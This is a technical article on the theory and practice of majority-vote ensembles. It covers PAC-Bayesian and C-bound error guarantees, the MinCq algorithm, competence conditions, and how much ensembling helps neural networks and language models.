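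| Which vote to keep | Average test error | Probability that the C-bound is better |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest C-bound on the training examples | 14.3% | |
| Lowest vote error on the training examples | 15.1% | 91% |
| Lowest vote error on a withheld tenth of the examples | 17.0% | 86% |
| Lowest error in five-fold cross-validation | 14.4% | 57% |
| The vote after all 1,000 rounds | 15.0% | 90% |

Five-fold cross-validation trains on four fifths of the examples, tests on the remaining fifth and repeats this for each fifth. It did about as well as the C-bound, but it takes longer to run. The training error is a poor guide because it can stop improving early. On the sonar data, it was lowest at round 20, where the vote's test error was 25.0%. The C-bound kept falling until round 688, where the test error was 19.2%. On the glass data, however, using the C-bound to choose the round gave round 72,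 with a test error of 25.2%, while the vote after all 1,000 rounds had an error of 19.6%.

### MinCq: choosing weights to minimise the bound

If the C-bound follows the vote's error so closely, a learning algorithm could choose the voters' weights to minimize the bound instead of the number of training mistakes. Finding the weights that make the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. *From PAC-Bayes Bounds to Quadratic Programs for Majority Votes* (Laviolette, Marchand and Roy, 2011) introduced MinCq, an algorithm that minimizes the C-bound.

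Their starting point was the C-bound in terms of the margin, M, which equals 1 − 2W:

C-bound = 1 − (average of M)²/(average of M²).

In their first attempts, the weights that minimised this expression overfitted the training examples. These weights also tended to make both averages almost zero, which brings the fraction close to 0/0, where a small error in either average greatly changes the result.

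MinCq solves the second problem by fixing the average margin at a chosen value, μ, and minimising the average of M². It can do this because shrinking all the margins by the same factor changes neither the winner of any vote nor the C-bound. If you halve every margin, for example, the square of the average margin and the average squared margin both fall to a quarter, so their ratio, which determines the C-bound, stays the same.

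To limit overfitting, MinCq also restricts the weights. It pairs each of the n voters with an opposite that always gives the other answer, and each pair has a total weight of 1/n. A voter's net influence is its own weight minus its opposite's, which ranges from −1/n to 1/n. Laviolette and colleagues proved that this restriction doesn't rule out any possible vote, since you can scale all the influences down to fit this range without changing the outcome.

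Because of that cap, μ controls how far the weights can depart from an equal vote. At the largest possible μ, every voter must have the full influence of 1/n, with the sign reversed for voters that are usually wrong. A smaller μ makes it possible to give less influence to voters that make the same mistakes. Laviolette and colleagues chose μ by cross-validation.

For example, suppose five voters are each wrong 30% of the time. Three of them always give identical answers, and the other two err independently of everyone else. In an equal vote the three copies always win, so the vote error is 30%. The largest possible μ, 0.4, forces this equal vote. At μ = 0.24, MinCq gives each independent voter the full influence of 1/5 and each copy only 1/15. The copies together then count as one voter, so the vote error falls to that of three independent voters, 21.6%. The C-bound falls from 70% to 64%.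 The log-odds weights for independent voters would not correct for the copies, because they depend only on each voter's accuracy, and all five voters are equally accurate.

Minimising the average of M² under these conditions is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly. Laviolette and colleagues tested MinCq on 20 data sets, first with decision stumps as voters. MinCq had a lower test error than AdaBoost on 11 and a higher one on 6, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Compared with MDBoost, another algorithm that controls the variance of the margin, its error was lower on 12 and higher on 6 (p = 0.12).

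They also compared MinCq with the support vector machine (SVM), then a leading method. An SVM's decision amounts to a weighted vote among the training examples. Each example votes for its own class, and its vote counts more the more similar it is to the new item. With voters based on the same measure of similarity, MinCq did better than the SVM on 11 data sets and worse on 3 (p = 0.03). (The paper's text gives 6 losses, but its results table shows 3, which also fits the p-value.) The choice of voters often mattered more than the algorithm. On a data set of tic-tac-toe positions, MinCq's error was 34.4% with stumps and 1.7% with similarity voters.

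MinCq's quadratic program uses the right answers only to fix the average margin. The quantity it minimises depends on how often pairs of voters agree, which can also be measured on unlabelled examples. Laviolette and colleagues built a second version, TMinCq, to use these examples and tested it on six data sets with either 10 or 100 labelled examples. Its error was lower than that of an SVM that also used unlabelled examples in 5 of the 12 comparisons. With 100 labelled examples, TMinCq's error was lower on two data sets by less than one percentage point and higher on the other four by 2.7 to 8.1 points.

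Larger tests in 2015 gave mixed results. Germain and colleagues made 45 tasks from a collection of handwritten digits, each of which involved telling two digits apart after training on 500 examples. MinCq beat AdaBoost and the SVM on these tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On 31 assorted data sets, MinCq did about as well as the other methods. On four sets of Amazon reviews, its error matched the SVM's or was at most 0.2 percentage points lower.

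In 2021, Viallard and colleagues compared MinCq with newer algorithms, using 100 decision trees as voters on 16 data sets. MinCq's average test error was 7.8%, compared with 5.9% for the best methods. MinCq is slow on large data sets, so they gave it only 400 training examples on the seven largest, and about 70% of the gap comes from those seven data sets.

Despite MinCq's good results, the upper limits that Germain and colleagues could prove for its error on new examples were close to 100% in most of the 2015 experiments. The voters were weak, and cross-validation chose a μ of about 0.0001, which puts the C-bound back near 0/0. They obtained better limits with 100 stronger decision trees on a data set of mushrooms, where a larger μ was possible. The lowest limits were under 20%, and the vote's error on the test examples was below 0.1%.

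## 2019 to 2026: Estimating the bounds from data

The C-bound and the factor-of-two bound use the voters' true error rates, meaning their rates on an unlimited supply of new questions, which nobody knows. A hospital can count its radiologists' mistakes on X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, but those X-rays may have been easier than usual. Learning theorists call a bound stated in true quantities an oracle bound, and one computed from a finite sample an empirical bound. The empirical bound has to be larger, to allow for a lucky sample. With MinCq, the difference was so large that the guaranteed limit on error was close to 100% even for votes with low test errors.

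### Paying for the choice of weights

If a single tree picked in advance misclassifies 10% of 1,000 new examples, its true error is below about 12% with 95% confidence. Bounding the error of a vote is harder when the same examples also set each voter's weight. Among 100 trees, a few will do well on the sample by luck, and weights that favour them make the vote look better than it is.

PAC-Bayesian theory deals with this by using two sets of weights. You fix the prior weighting before looking at the sample, usually by giving every voter the same weight. You may then choose the learned weighting in any way you like, but the guarantee includes a penalty for its distance from the prior. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

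KL = the sum, over the voters, of learned weight × ln(learned weight / prior weight).

With 100 trees and an equal prior, the KL divergence is 0 if the learned weights are also equal, 2.3 if ten trees share all the weight equally, and 4.6 if one tree has all of it.

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, give one version of the guarantee as

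true mean error ≤ ê + √(2êK/n) + 2K/n, where K = KL + ln(2√n/δ).

Here ê is the mean error on a sample of n examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, set to 5%. The guarantee covers every learned weighting at once, so the limit stays valid even when an algorithm searches for the weighting with the smallest limit. Theorists call such an algorithm self-bounding.

The examples must be ones the voters were not trained on. In a random forest, each tree already has such examples, called its out-of-bag examples. Masegosa and colleagues trained a forest of 100 trees on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Every tree had at least about 20,400 unseen images, and the mean error on them was 18.7%. With equal weights, the formula limits the true mean error to 20.0%. Giving all the weight to a single tree with the same measured error raises the limit to 20.4%. The increase is only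 about a third of a percentage point, so the formula does little to discourage an algorithm that chooses the weights from putting them all on one tree.

### The C-bound's denominator

Written with the mean error e and the joint error J, the C-bound is

vote error ≤ (J − e²)/(J − e + ¼).

To turn this into a guarantee, you have to assume the least favourable values that the sample allows, which make the numerator large and the denominator small. On the digits, the joint error J was 7.7%, and the measured values give a limit of 0.042/0.140, or 29.9%. But the joint error of two trees can only be measured on images that neither trained on, and some pairs shared only about 7,300 of those. The sample is consistent with a joint error between 6.4% and 9.0% and a mean error between 17.5% and 19.9%. Within these ranges, the largest numerator is 0.060 and the smallest denominator is 0.116, so the guaranteed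 limit is 51.7%.

Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin found in 2019 that the factor-of-two bound usually gave smaller guaranteed limits on error than the C-bound for standard random forests, according to Masegosa and colleagues. The factor-of-two bound doubles a single estimate, so a small error in that estimate stays small.

### Four times the joint error

Masegosa and colleagues looked for a bound that also contains a single estimated quantity but takes account of shared mistakes. The vote can be wrong only on questions where the error share W is at least one half. On those questions 4W² is at least 1, and on all others it is at least 0. The vote error is therefore at most the average of 4W². Two voters drawn at random are both wrong on a question with probability W², so the average of W² is the joint error, and

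vote error ≤ 4J.

This limit holds for any number of possible answers. For the four arrangements of three voters with a mean error of 20%, it compares with the other limits as follows.

| Where the mistakes fall | Vote error | Joint error J | Four times J | C-bound | Twice the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on different questions | 0% | 6.7% | 26.7% | 22.9% | 40% |
| Independently | 10.4% | 9.3% | 37.3% | 37.2% | 40% |
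| Two voters on each of three questions | 30% | 13.3% | 53.3% | 50.9% | 40% |
| All on the same two questions | 20% | 20% | 80% | 64.0% | 40% |

Four times J is smaller than twice the mean error e exactly when J is less than e/2, meaning that if one randomly drawn voter is wrong, a second has less than an even chance of being wrong too. With two options, J equals e − d/2, where d is the disagreement, so the condition becomes d > e. The C-bound crosses the factor-of-two bound at d = e, where all three limits are equal. This agrees with the order that Viallard and colleagues proved, in which the factor-of-two bound is the largest of the three when d > e and the smallest when d < e.

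With more than two options, only the condition on J is reliable, because two voters can disagree while both are wrong. On Connect-4, a data set of game positions with three possible outcomes, the trees of Masegosa and colleagues had a disagreement of 34.3%, above their mean error of 30.0%. But four times their joint error was 62.1%, more than the 60.0% from doubling the mean error.

The joint-error bound is weaker than the C-bound. For a very large group of independent voters, the C-bound falls to zero, but J approaches e², so the joint-error bound falls only to 4e². With a mean error of 30%, that is 36%, although the vote is almost always right. Since J is never smaller than e², the joint-error bound cannot prove that voting helps if the mean error is 25% or more.

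### What the guarantees were worth on real forests

Masegosa and colleagues computed the bounds for equally weighted forests of 100 trees on 17 data sets. They kept 20% of each data set for testing and repeated the experiment 50 times. On the Protein data set, every limit was above 100%. On the other 16, the factor-of-two bound gave the smallest limit 11 times and the joint-error bound 5 times.

Four of the data sets show how much estimation weakens each bound. Each pair of percentages gives the value calculated from the measured averages, followed by the guaranteed limit.

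| Data set (number of options) | Fewest examples for a pair of trees | Vote error on test examples | Twice the mean error | Four times the joint error | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice (2) | 293 | 3.0% | 35.1%, 45.4% | 19.9%, 43.7% | 15.2%, over 100% |
| Letters (26) | 2,032 | 3.6% | 37.3%, 41.5% | 36.0%, 46.6% | 36.0%, 83.7% |
| Adult (2) | 3,360 | 16.9% | 41.7%, 45.2% | 48.6%, 57.9% | 47.8%, 88.8% |
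| MNIST digits (10) | 7,338 | 3.1% | 37.3%, 39.6% | 30.7%, 35.9% | 29.9%, 51.7% |

On the Letters data, the joint-error bound and the C-bound have the same value before estimation, but estimation weakens the C-bound more than four times as much. With two options, the C-bound can be written in other ways that are equal when computed from the true quantities but differ after estimation. The best of these gave 48.4% on Splice and 57.2% on Adult, still no better than the simplest bound.

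The vote beat the average tree on all 17 data sets, but none of the guaranteed limits proves that voting helped, because each was at least as high as the average tree's error. On Splice, the C-bound computed from the measured rates was 15.2%, below the trees' mean error of 17.6%, so it would have proved a gain if the true rates had equalled the measured ones.

You can get a much smaller limit on the error by testing the finished vote on examples not used to build it. The forest misclassified 3.1% of the 14,000 digits kept for testing, which puts its true error below about 3.4% with 95% confidence. The limits in the table use only the training data, so they are useful when data are too scarce to set any aside, and they can guide an algorithm that chooses the weights.

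Smaller bootstrap samples partly remedy the shortage of examples for pairs of trees. Masegosa and colleagues also trained each tree on a sample half the usual size, which left about three times as many unseen examples for each pair. The joint-error limit on Splice fell from 43.7% to 35.8%, while the vote's test error rose only from 3.0% to 3.4%. On the digits the limit rose from 35.9% to 38.3% because the trees had become worse. With the smaller samples, the joint-error bound gave the smallest limit on 6 of the 16 data sets.

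Unlabelled examples help less than the formula for disagreement suggests, because a guarantee needs a lower limit on the disagreement d. Disagreement is common, and the uncertainty about a common event shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, whereas for a rare event, such as two good voters failing together, it shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect a gain only if there are more unlabelled examples than the square of the number of labelled ones, which means more than a million unconfirmed X-rays for 1,000 confirmed ones.

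### Letting the bound choose the weights

The factor-of-two bound gave the smallest limits for most data sets, but minimizing it is a poor way to choose weights. Masegosa and colleagues adjusted the weights of the 100 trees to minimize each bound, then measured the weighted vote's error on the test examples.

| Data set | Equal weights | Weights that minimise the factor-of-two bound | Weights that minimise the joint-error bound |
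|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.1% | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| Letters | 3.6% | 15.0% | 3.8% |
| Splice | 3.0% | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| Adult | 16.9% | 19.1% | 17.0% |
| Sensorless (motor faults) | 0.13% | 1.30% | 0.12% |

Minimising the factor-of-two bound made the vote worse on 16 of the 17 data sets. On the other, a set of mushrooms, no vote made any mistakes. Minimising the bound put nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees. The mean error depends only on each tree's own error, so without the penalty the bound is always smallest when the best tree gets all the weight, and the penalty for doing so is small. On the digits, the mean error fell only from 18.7% to 17.6%, while the joint error rose from 7.7% to 12.9%, so the resulting vote was hardly better than one tree.

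The joint error weights each pair of voters by the product of their weights, so concentrating the weight on a few voters tends to raise it. It also accounts for duplicates. In the earlier example with five equally accurate voters, three of them copies, every weighting has the same mean error and so the same factor-of-two bound. But four times the joint error is 73% with equal weights and 64% when the three copies share the weight of one voter, which is the weighting MinCq found.

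For random forests, the joint-error bound's weights were never more than half a percentage point worse than equal weights, but they were never much better. This is unsurprising, since the trees all come from the same procedure and differ little in quality.

Learned weights matter more when the voters are of different kinds. Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, combined seven classifiers, three of which were versions of the nearest-neighbour method and likely to make similar mistakes. The vote with equal weights beat the best single classifier on 8 of 17 data sets. With weights that minimise the joint-error bound, it did so on 14. On a data set of motor faults, the equal vote was wrong 18.2% of the time, while the vote with learned weights matched the best classifier's 2.1%.

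The factor-of-two bound still gave the lowest error guarantee on all 17 data sets. On the Letters data, for instance, it guaranteed an error of at most 15.9% for a vote that was wrong 6.7% of the time, while the joint-error bound guaranteed at most 26.8% for a vote that was wrong 5.4% of the time. Choosing between these two votes by their guarantees would therefore have selected the less accurate one.

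### Repairing the C-bound

Wu and colleagues also found a way to keep estimated quantities out of the C-bound's denominator. The proof of the C-bound gives a limit for every positive number b, and only its last step substitutes the best one. That b depends on the variance and the mean error, which is how the estimated quantities get into the denominator. If you stop one step earlier and write μ for e − b, you have

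vote error ≤ (J − 2μe + μ²)/(½ − μ)²

for any number μ below one half. Setting μ to 0 gives four times the joint error, and the best μ gives the C-bound. The denominator now contains only μ, which the algorithm chooses, and it may do so after seeing the data.

On the digits, the best μ for the measured rates is 0.053. Because that is close to zero, the new bound can gain little over the joint-error bound, and the allowance for estimating a second quantity cancels that gain. With learned weights, the guaranteed limits were 36.0% for the new bound and 35.4% for the joint-error bound. Over all the forests, the two bounds were about equally tight. With the seven mixed classifiers, the new bound was tighter on 11 of 17 data sets.

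In a second version, Wu and colleagues estimated the whole numerator at once. Each voter gets a score of 1 − μ when it is wrong and −μ when it is right, so the numerator is the average product of two voters' scores. If this product varies little between examples, its average can be estimated more precisely with a suitable inequality. Minimising this version often gave slightly more accurate forests, but its limits were looser, at 38.5% on the digits.

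Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, traced the looseness to the inequality. The product of two scores can take only three values, because both voters are wrong, both are right, or one is wrong. The kl inequality, the sharpest standard one, is nearly exact for quantities with two values but can be loose for those with more. Wu and Seldin split the product into the amount above the middle value and the amount below it. Each part takes only two values, zero and a fixed number, so they could apply the kl inequality to each separately. The resulting limits were about as small as those of the joint-error bound, and sometimes smaller.

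Better estimation cannot tighten these bounds much. On the digits, four times the measured joint error is 30.7%, so only about five points of the 35.9% bound come from the finite sample. The rest would remain even with unlimited data, although the vote is wrong only 3.1% of the time.

### Certifying the vote itself

The loss comes from bounding the vote indirectly, through the errors of single voters or pairs. It is clearest on Protein, a data set with three options, where the trees had a mean error of 53.9% and a joint error of 31.3%. Twice the mean error is 108% and four times the joint error is 125%, so neither bound rules anything out, yet the vote was wrong only 33.0% of the time.

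Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, describe an older attempt to approximate the vote more closely, the binomial bound. It uses the probability that at least half of N randomly drawn voters are wrong. Whenever the full vote is wrong, this probability is at least one half, so the vote error is at most twice the probability's average over the questions. A larger N makes the sample behave more like the full vote, but the penalty grows in proportion to N and the factor of two remains.

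Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues removed the factor in 2021, in *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound*. Earlier PAC-Bayesian guarantees bound the error of a single voter drawn at random. As Bastian and colleagues explain, the 2021 method instead draws a set of weights at random and takes the weighted vote. The prior and the learned distribution are then distributions over weighted votes, so the guarantee directly bounds the average error of those votes.

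The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter for each voter. A voter with a larger parameter receives more weight on average, and raising all the parameters together makes the draws more alike. With two options, the average error has an exact formula because the total weight of the wrong voters on a question follows a beta distribution. Its two parameters are the sum of the wrong voters' parameters and the sum of the right voters' parameters. The vote is wrong when the wrong voters' total weight exceeds one half.

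Suppose one of three voters is wrong. If every parameter is 1, a randomly drawn vote is wrong 25% of the time, because the wrong voter sometimes gets more than half the weight. If every parameter is 10, the vote is wrong only 3.1% of the time. The algorithm can calculate the average error for any parameters and adjust them to minimize the guaranteed limit on error. Because the prior is broad, the penalty helps keep the distribution from becoming too narrow.

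However, the guarantee applies to a procedure that draws new weights for every question, so the same patient's scan could get different diagnoses on two occasions. Bastian and colleagues draw the weights once and keep them. Their guarantee holds with 95% probability over the sample and that single draw, so it applies to one fixed vote. It does not cover drawing repeatedly and keeping the vote that looks best. They derived two penalties. The first compares how likely the drawn weights are under the learned distribution and under the prior. The second compares the two distributions as a whole, and is easier to minimise but gives larger limits.

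They compared both versions with Zantedeschi's method and with the factor-of-two, binomial and joint-error bounds, learning the weights by minimising each bound. On data sets with two options, the voters were decision stumps with thresholds set in advance. On data sets with more than two, they trained a forest on each half of the training data and used the other half to learn its weights, so the certificate covers a weighted average of two votes' errors instead of the error of one vote. They left out the C-bound because the available methods for minimising it work only with two options and don't extend easily to large data sets.

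All the methods had similar test errors, but the direct certificates were much smaller than the older bounds on every data set. On Protein, the older bounds again exceeded 100%. Zantedeschi's random votes had the smallest bounds on every data set except Splice, where one of the fixed votes did better. Fixing the vote therefore loosens the guarantee only slightly, and the fixed vote with the looser penalty also trained faster than the random votes on every data set.

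## 2022 to 2026: When voting helps neural networks

The bounds in the previous section cover every possible arrangement of mistakes, so they can rarely show that a vote beats its average member, let alone by how much. People who train large neural networks want to know how much voting will help, because each extra network takes as much computation to train and run as the first, and the gains have been uneven.

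The standard method, called a deep ensemble, is to train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), a single network misclassified 19.3% of the images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a deep ensemble misclassified 17.8%, which is 8% fewer errors. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the ensemble made 17% fewer errors. By comparison, Breiman's random forest made 82% fewer errors than its average tree on the letters data.

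### A condition under which voting cannot hurt

Theisen and colleagues looked for a condition that makes the vote's gains (W on each question where fewer than half the voters are wrong) outweigh its losses (up to 1 − W on each of the others). They call a group of voters competent if, for every t from 0 to one half,

P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t),

where P is the proportion of questions. In words, gains of at least t must be at least as common as losses of at least t, whatever the size of t. The largest gains come from narrow wins and the largest losses from narrow defeats, so competence mostly requires that narrow defeats be no more common than equally narrow wins.

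The proof that a competent group's vote is no worse than its average member amounts to pairing up questions. List the questions on which fewer than half the voters are wrong, starting with the largest W. Then list the remaining questions, starting with the largest 1 − W. If the group is competent, each entry in the first list is at least as large as the entry in the same place in the second. Every question with a wrong majority therefore has its own partner with a right majority, and the partner's error share is at least 1 − W. The two error shares add up to at least 1. Summing over all the pairs shows that the total of W is at least the number of questions with a wrong majority or a tie. Dividing by the number of questions gives

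mean error ≥ vote error.

Three voters are competent as a group if they pass two checks. Their majority vote must be right on at least half the questions, and exactly one voter must be wrong at least as often as exactly two are. In the arrangement where two voters miss each of three questions, exactly two are wrong on 30% of questions, and no question has exactly one wrong voter. This group fails the second check, so it is not competent, and its vote error of 30% is above its mean error of 20%. Three identical voters that are right on at least half the questions pass both checks, but voting does not reduce their error.

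A group can also gain from voting without meeting the competence condition. Suppose that, in a group of five, exactly one voter is wrong on 30% of the questions, exactly three are wrong on another 10%, and everyone is right on the rest. The mean error is 12% and the vote error is 10%. The condition fails at t = 0.4 because the group is wrong by three votes to two on 10% of the questions and never right by that margin.

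The C-bound requires only a mean error below one half. This allows the worst case that Bax described, where the vote of a large group errs nearly twice as often as its average member, but the competence condition rules it out.

A single tied question is enough to make a group incompetent, because the left side of the condition is zero at t = ½. *How many classifiers do we need?* solves this by breaking ties with a fixed rule, such as giving one voter slightly more weight, and moving the tied questions to the left side.

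Theisen and colleagues checked competence on examples the voters had not seen in training. Competence held for random forests and for several kinds of neural network, including image classifiers tested on blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs. It failed slightly on two of seven language tasks, possibly because the test sets were small.

### Comparing disagreement with error

Competence guarantees that a vote does no harm, but it does not say how much the vote helps. Theisen and colleagues measured the gain by the proportion of the average member's errors that the vote removes,

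I = (mean error − vote error) / mean error.

They compared this relative improvement with the disagreement-error ratio,

R = disagreement / mean error.

With two options, R is above 1 when a wrong voter's randomly drawn partner is more likely to be right than wrong.

For a competent group answering questions with K options, Theisen and colleagues proved that

R ≥ I ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × R − (3K − 4)/K.

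The upper limit holds even without competence, because a vote can improve on a member only where the two give different answers. The probability that a random member differs from the vote is 1 minus the winning answer's share of the votes, which is never more than the probability that two random members differ. The vote's error rate therefore cannot be lower than the average member's by more than the rate at which two random members disagree.

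The same pairing of questions gives the lower limit. When the majority is wrong on a question, that question and its partner together add at least 2W² + 2(1 − W)² to the total of 2W². This equals 1 + (2W − 1)², which is at least 1. The average of W² is the joint error J, so the vote error of a competent group is at most 2J, half the limit that Masegosa and colleagues proved for all groups. With two options, J is the mean error minus half the disagreement, so I ≥ R − 1. With more options, two wrong voters can give different answers, which weakens the lower limit. For ten options the limit is 1.8R − 2.6, which is positive only if R is above about 1.44.

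Suppose two-option voters are wrong 10% of the time. If they disagree on 15% of the questions, R is 1.5 and a competent vote removes at least half of the errors, leaving an error rate of at most 5%. If they disagree on only 4%, R is 0.4 and their vote has an error rate of at least 6%.

The four arrangements of three voters show how wide the limits can be.

| Where the mistakes fall | R | Lower limit on I | Actual I | Upper limit on I |
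|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on different questions | 1.33 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Independently | 1.07 | 7% | 48% | 100% |
| Two voters on each of three questions | 0.67 | none, not competent | −50% | 67% |
| All on the same two questions | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the previous section, the joint-error bound of 4J limited the error of the handwritten-digit forest to 35.9%. If the forest is competent, the bound halves to 2J and the limit drops to 18.0%, slightly below the 18.7% error measured for its average tree.

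Theisen and colleagues tested the link between I and R by varying the size of the voters in eight settings, which covered image recognition and tabular data such as measurements from thyroid patients. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both of which used the thyroid data. On the same data, random forests and simplified neural networks followed lines with different slopes, which the theory does not explain. So no single formula can convert R into a precise gain for every kind of voter, but R is still good for ranking groups made up of the same kind of voter.

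### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

The ratio helps explain why forests gain so much more than large networks. Theisen and colleagues compared interpolating networks, which get every training example right, with networks that still make some training errors.

Theisen and colleagues first used simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. As these networks grew, R and I rose until the networks could just fit all their training examples, then fell. R was below 1 for the largest networks. They also trained groups of five ResNet18 networks, a common design for classifying images, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, varying the networks' width and the number of examples per training step. R and I behaved similarly. In every group with R below 1, the networks fitted the training data perfectly, and in some cases R dropped sharply just past the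 point where a perfect fit became possible.

Random forests can also fit their training data perfectly, but their gains do not fall when they do. R and I rise as the trees grow and level off once each tree fits its own sample. The tree then stops growing because it has nothing left to separate, whereas a network can keep getting larger.

Bayesian neural networks also gained a lot from voting. The voters are networks drawn at random, and those that explain the data better are more likely to be drawn. These networks do not fit every training example. R was above 1 on both image and film-review data.

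The results were much less favourable for BERT, a large language model that Theisen and colleagues used to classify sentences. Each of their 25 copies learned general English from a different random start, then learned seven language tasks from fairly small data sets. On all seven, R was below 1 and the gain was low. The copies made many of the same mistakes despite their different starts.

*OxEnsemble* (2025) has since used the same bounds to study how ensembles affect different groups within small data sets. Theorists have not yet explained why R falls so abruptly when networks begin to fit their data perfectly.

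### One larger network or several smaller ones

Even a modest gain from an ensemble may be useful, but the same computing power could instead go into one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared four ResNet18 networks with a single network four times as wide. The four networks averaged their probabilities instead of voting. Both approaches had a Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.084 on CIFAR-10. They also tended to help on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their improvements over one small network.

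Abe and colleagues tested whether the variety within an ensemble protects it when new images differ from the training images, as many researchers had hoped. They used 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and ensembles followed the same relationship. The ensembles were therefore more accurate on unfamiliar images only to the extent that a better single network would have been. Abe and colleagues limited their conclusion to neural networks and still recommended ensembles as a simple way to improve accuracy, since a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train.

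Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this result for simplified networks that predict numbers and have more adjustable features than training examples. The average of infinitely many such networks gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. With a limited number of features, an ensemble and a single network of the same total size give nearly the same predictions. The equivalence fails when the members have fewer features than training examples and so do not fit their data perfectly. The proof applies to averages, so it does not directly cover votes.

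Later experiments on language models revised this picture. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on a fixed collection of 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that comes next. They estimated that carefully tuned single models would approach a loss of 3.43 as they grew larger, while an ensemble of models with 300 million parameters each would approach 3.34 as more models were added. An ensemble of three such models already had a loss below 3.43.

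The best settings for a single model were not the best for an ensemble. When Kim and colleagues trained each member for more passes over the data, with a weaker penalty against overfitting, the estimated limit for the ensemble fell to 3.27. Breiman had found the same pattern with unpruned trees.

These models had little data and plenty of computing power. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared pairs and trios of models with larger single models that had the same total number of parameters or took the same amount of computation to train. Most of the ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger model, but the difference generally shrank as the models grew.

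They explain this with two trends. The gain from combining models falls as the models get larger, but the loss that combining cannot remove falls faster. In one family of public models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the gain by about 30% and the remaining loss by about 45%. If both trends continue, ensembles will eventually beat single models that use the same amount of computation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues present this as evidence against the 2022 conclusion of Abe and colleagues. For ordinary text, this is still mainly a forecast, and the estimate of the remaining loss depends on how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly. On specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where models of the same size disagreed more, some ensembles already outperformed the larger model.

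The answer also depends on how large the single network can be. In a simplified theoretical model with a fixed amount of data, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that widening one network works better at small budgets and adding networks works better at large ones, but only if network width is capped. A single network allowed to be sixteen times wider than the cap beat ensembles of up to 32 capped networks. An ensemble of the widest networks did better still.

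If one network is much stronger than the rest, adding the others may barely help. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026) tested every combination of six networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that an image with a disease gets a higher score than one without it. The combination that did best on validation data had only two members. Its AUROC on the test images was 0.831, compared with 0.828 for the strongest network alone. Larger combinations had slightly lower AUROCs than the pair.

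### Training networks to disagree

Because low disagreement limits the gain from voting, some researchers have rewarded networks for disagreeing during training. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested four such rewards on 574 image-classifying ensembles, most with four members. The rewards improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. They made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%.

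On ImageNet, three ResNet18 networks trained in the usual way had a joint accuracy of 71.5%. A moderate reward for disagreement lowered it to 71.1%, and a strong one lowered it to 70.2%. With a slight penalty for disagreement, it was 71.4%. Across the other experiments with large networks, 74% of the ensembles did as well or better when training discouraged disagreement.

Abe and colleagues explain the difference by which answers the reward for disagreement changes. It would help if it affected only the questions the group gets wrong, but there is no way to know during training which those will be. Most of the extra disagreement appeared on images that the ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. Large networks are right and confident on most images, so the error share W is already zero there, and new disagreement can only raise it. Small networks make more mistakes, so they have more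 to gain. Consistent with this explanation, large networks that predicted numbers did benefit from the reward, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

Combining networks of different designs adds variety without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of trained networks and found that mixing designs worked slightly better than using a single design when the members were equally good. Choosing better members helped far more, even though the best networks made very similar predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found much the same in language models, where rewarding disagreement increased the gain from combining the models but raised their individual losses by almost as much.

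Training an ensemble takes less compute when its models share part of their training, but the models are then less varied. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one language model part of the way, copied it, and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Copies that shared the first half of their training lost about 63% of the gain that separately trained models would have had. By extrapolation, copies that share the first 90% would lose about 82%.

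The loss is even larger with LoRA, which leaves a trained network fixed and trains only small additions to it. In the image tests that opened this section, a group of LoRA versions scored 80.68% on ImageNet, against 80.67% for the single network. The general reason, according to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), is that networks adapted from one shared network tend to settle on similar solutions. Separate training alone does not solve the problem, since the BERT models shared no training history and still gained little.

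### How many networks are enough

Someone who has trained two or three networks can estimate what more of them would add. In a group of N equally weighted voters, two random draws pick the same voter with probability 1/N. If two different networks disagree on a proportion D of the questions, then on average

disagreement = (1 − 1/N) × D.

The mean error does not depend on N, so the ratio R grows in the same way, reaching half its final value with two networks, 80% with five and 95% with twenty. *How many classifiers do we need?* proves that a particular group's disagreement varies randomly around this curve, and that this variation shrinks as the group grows.

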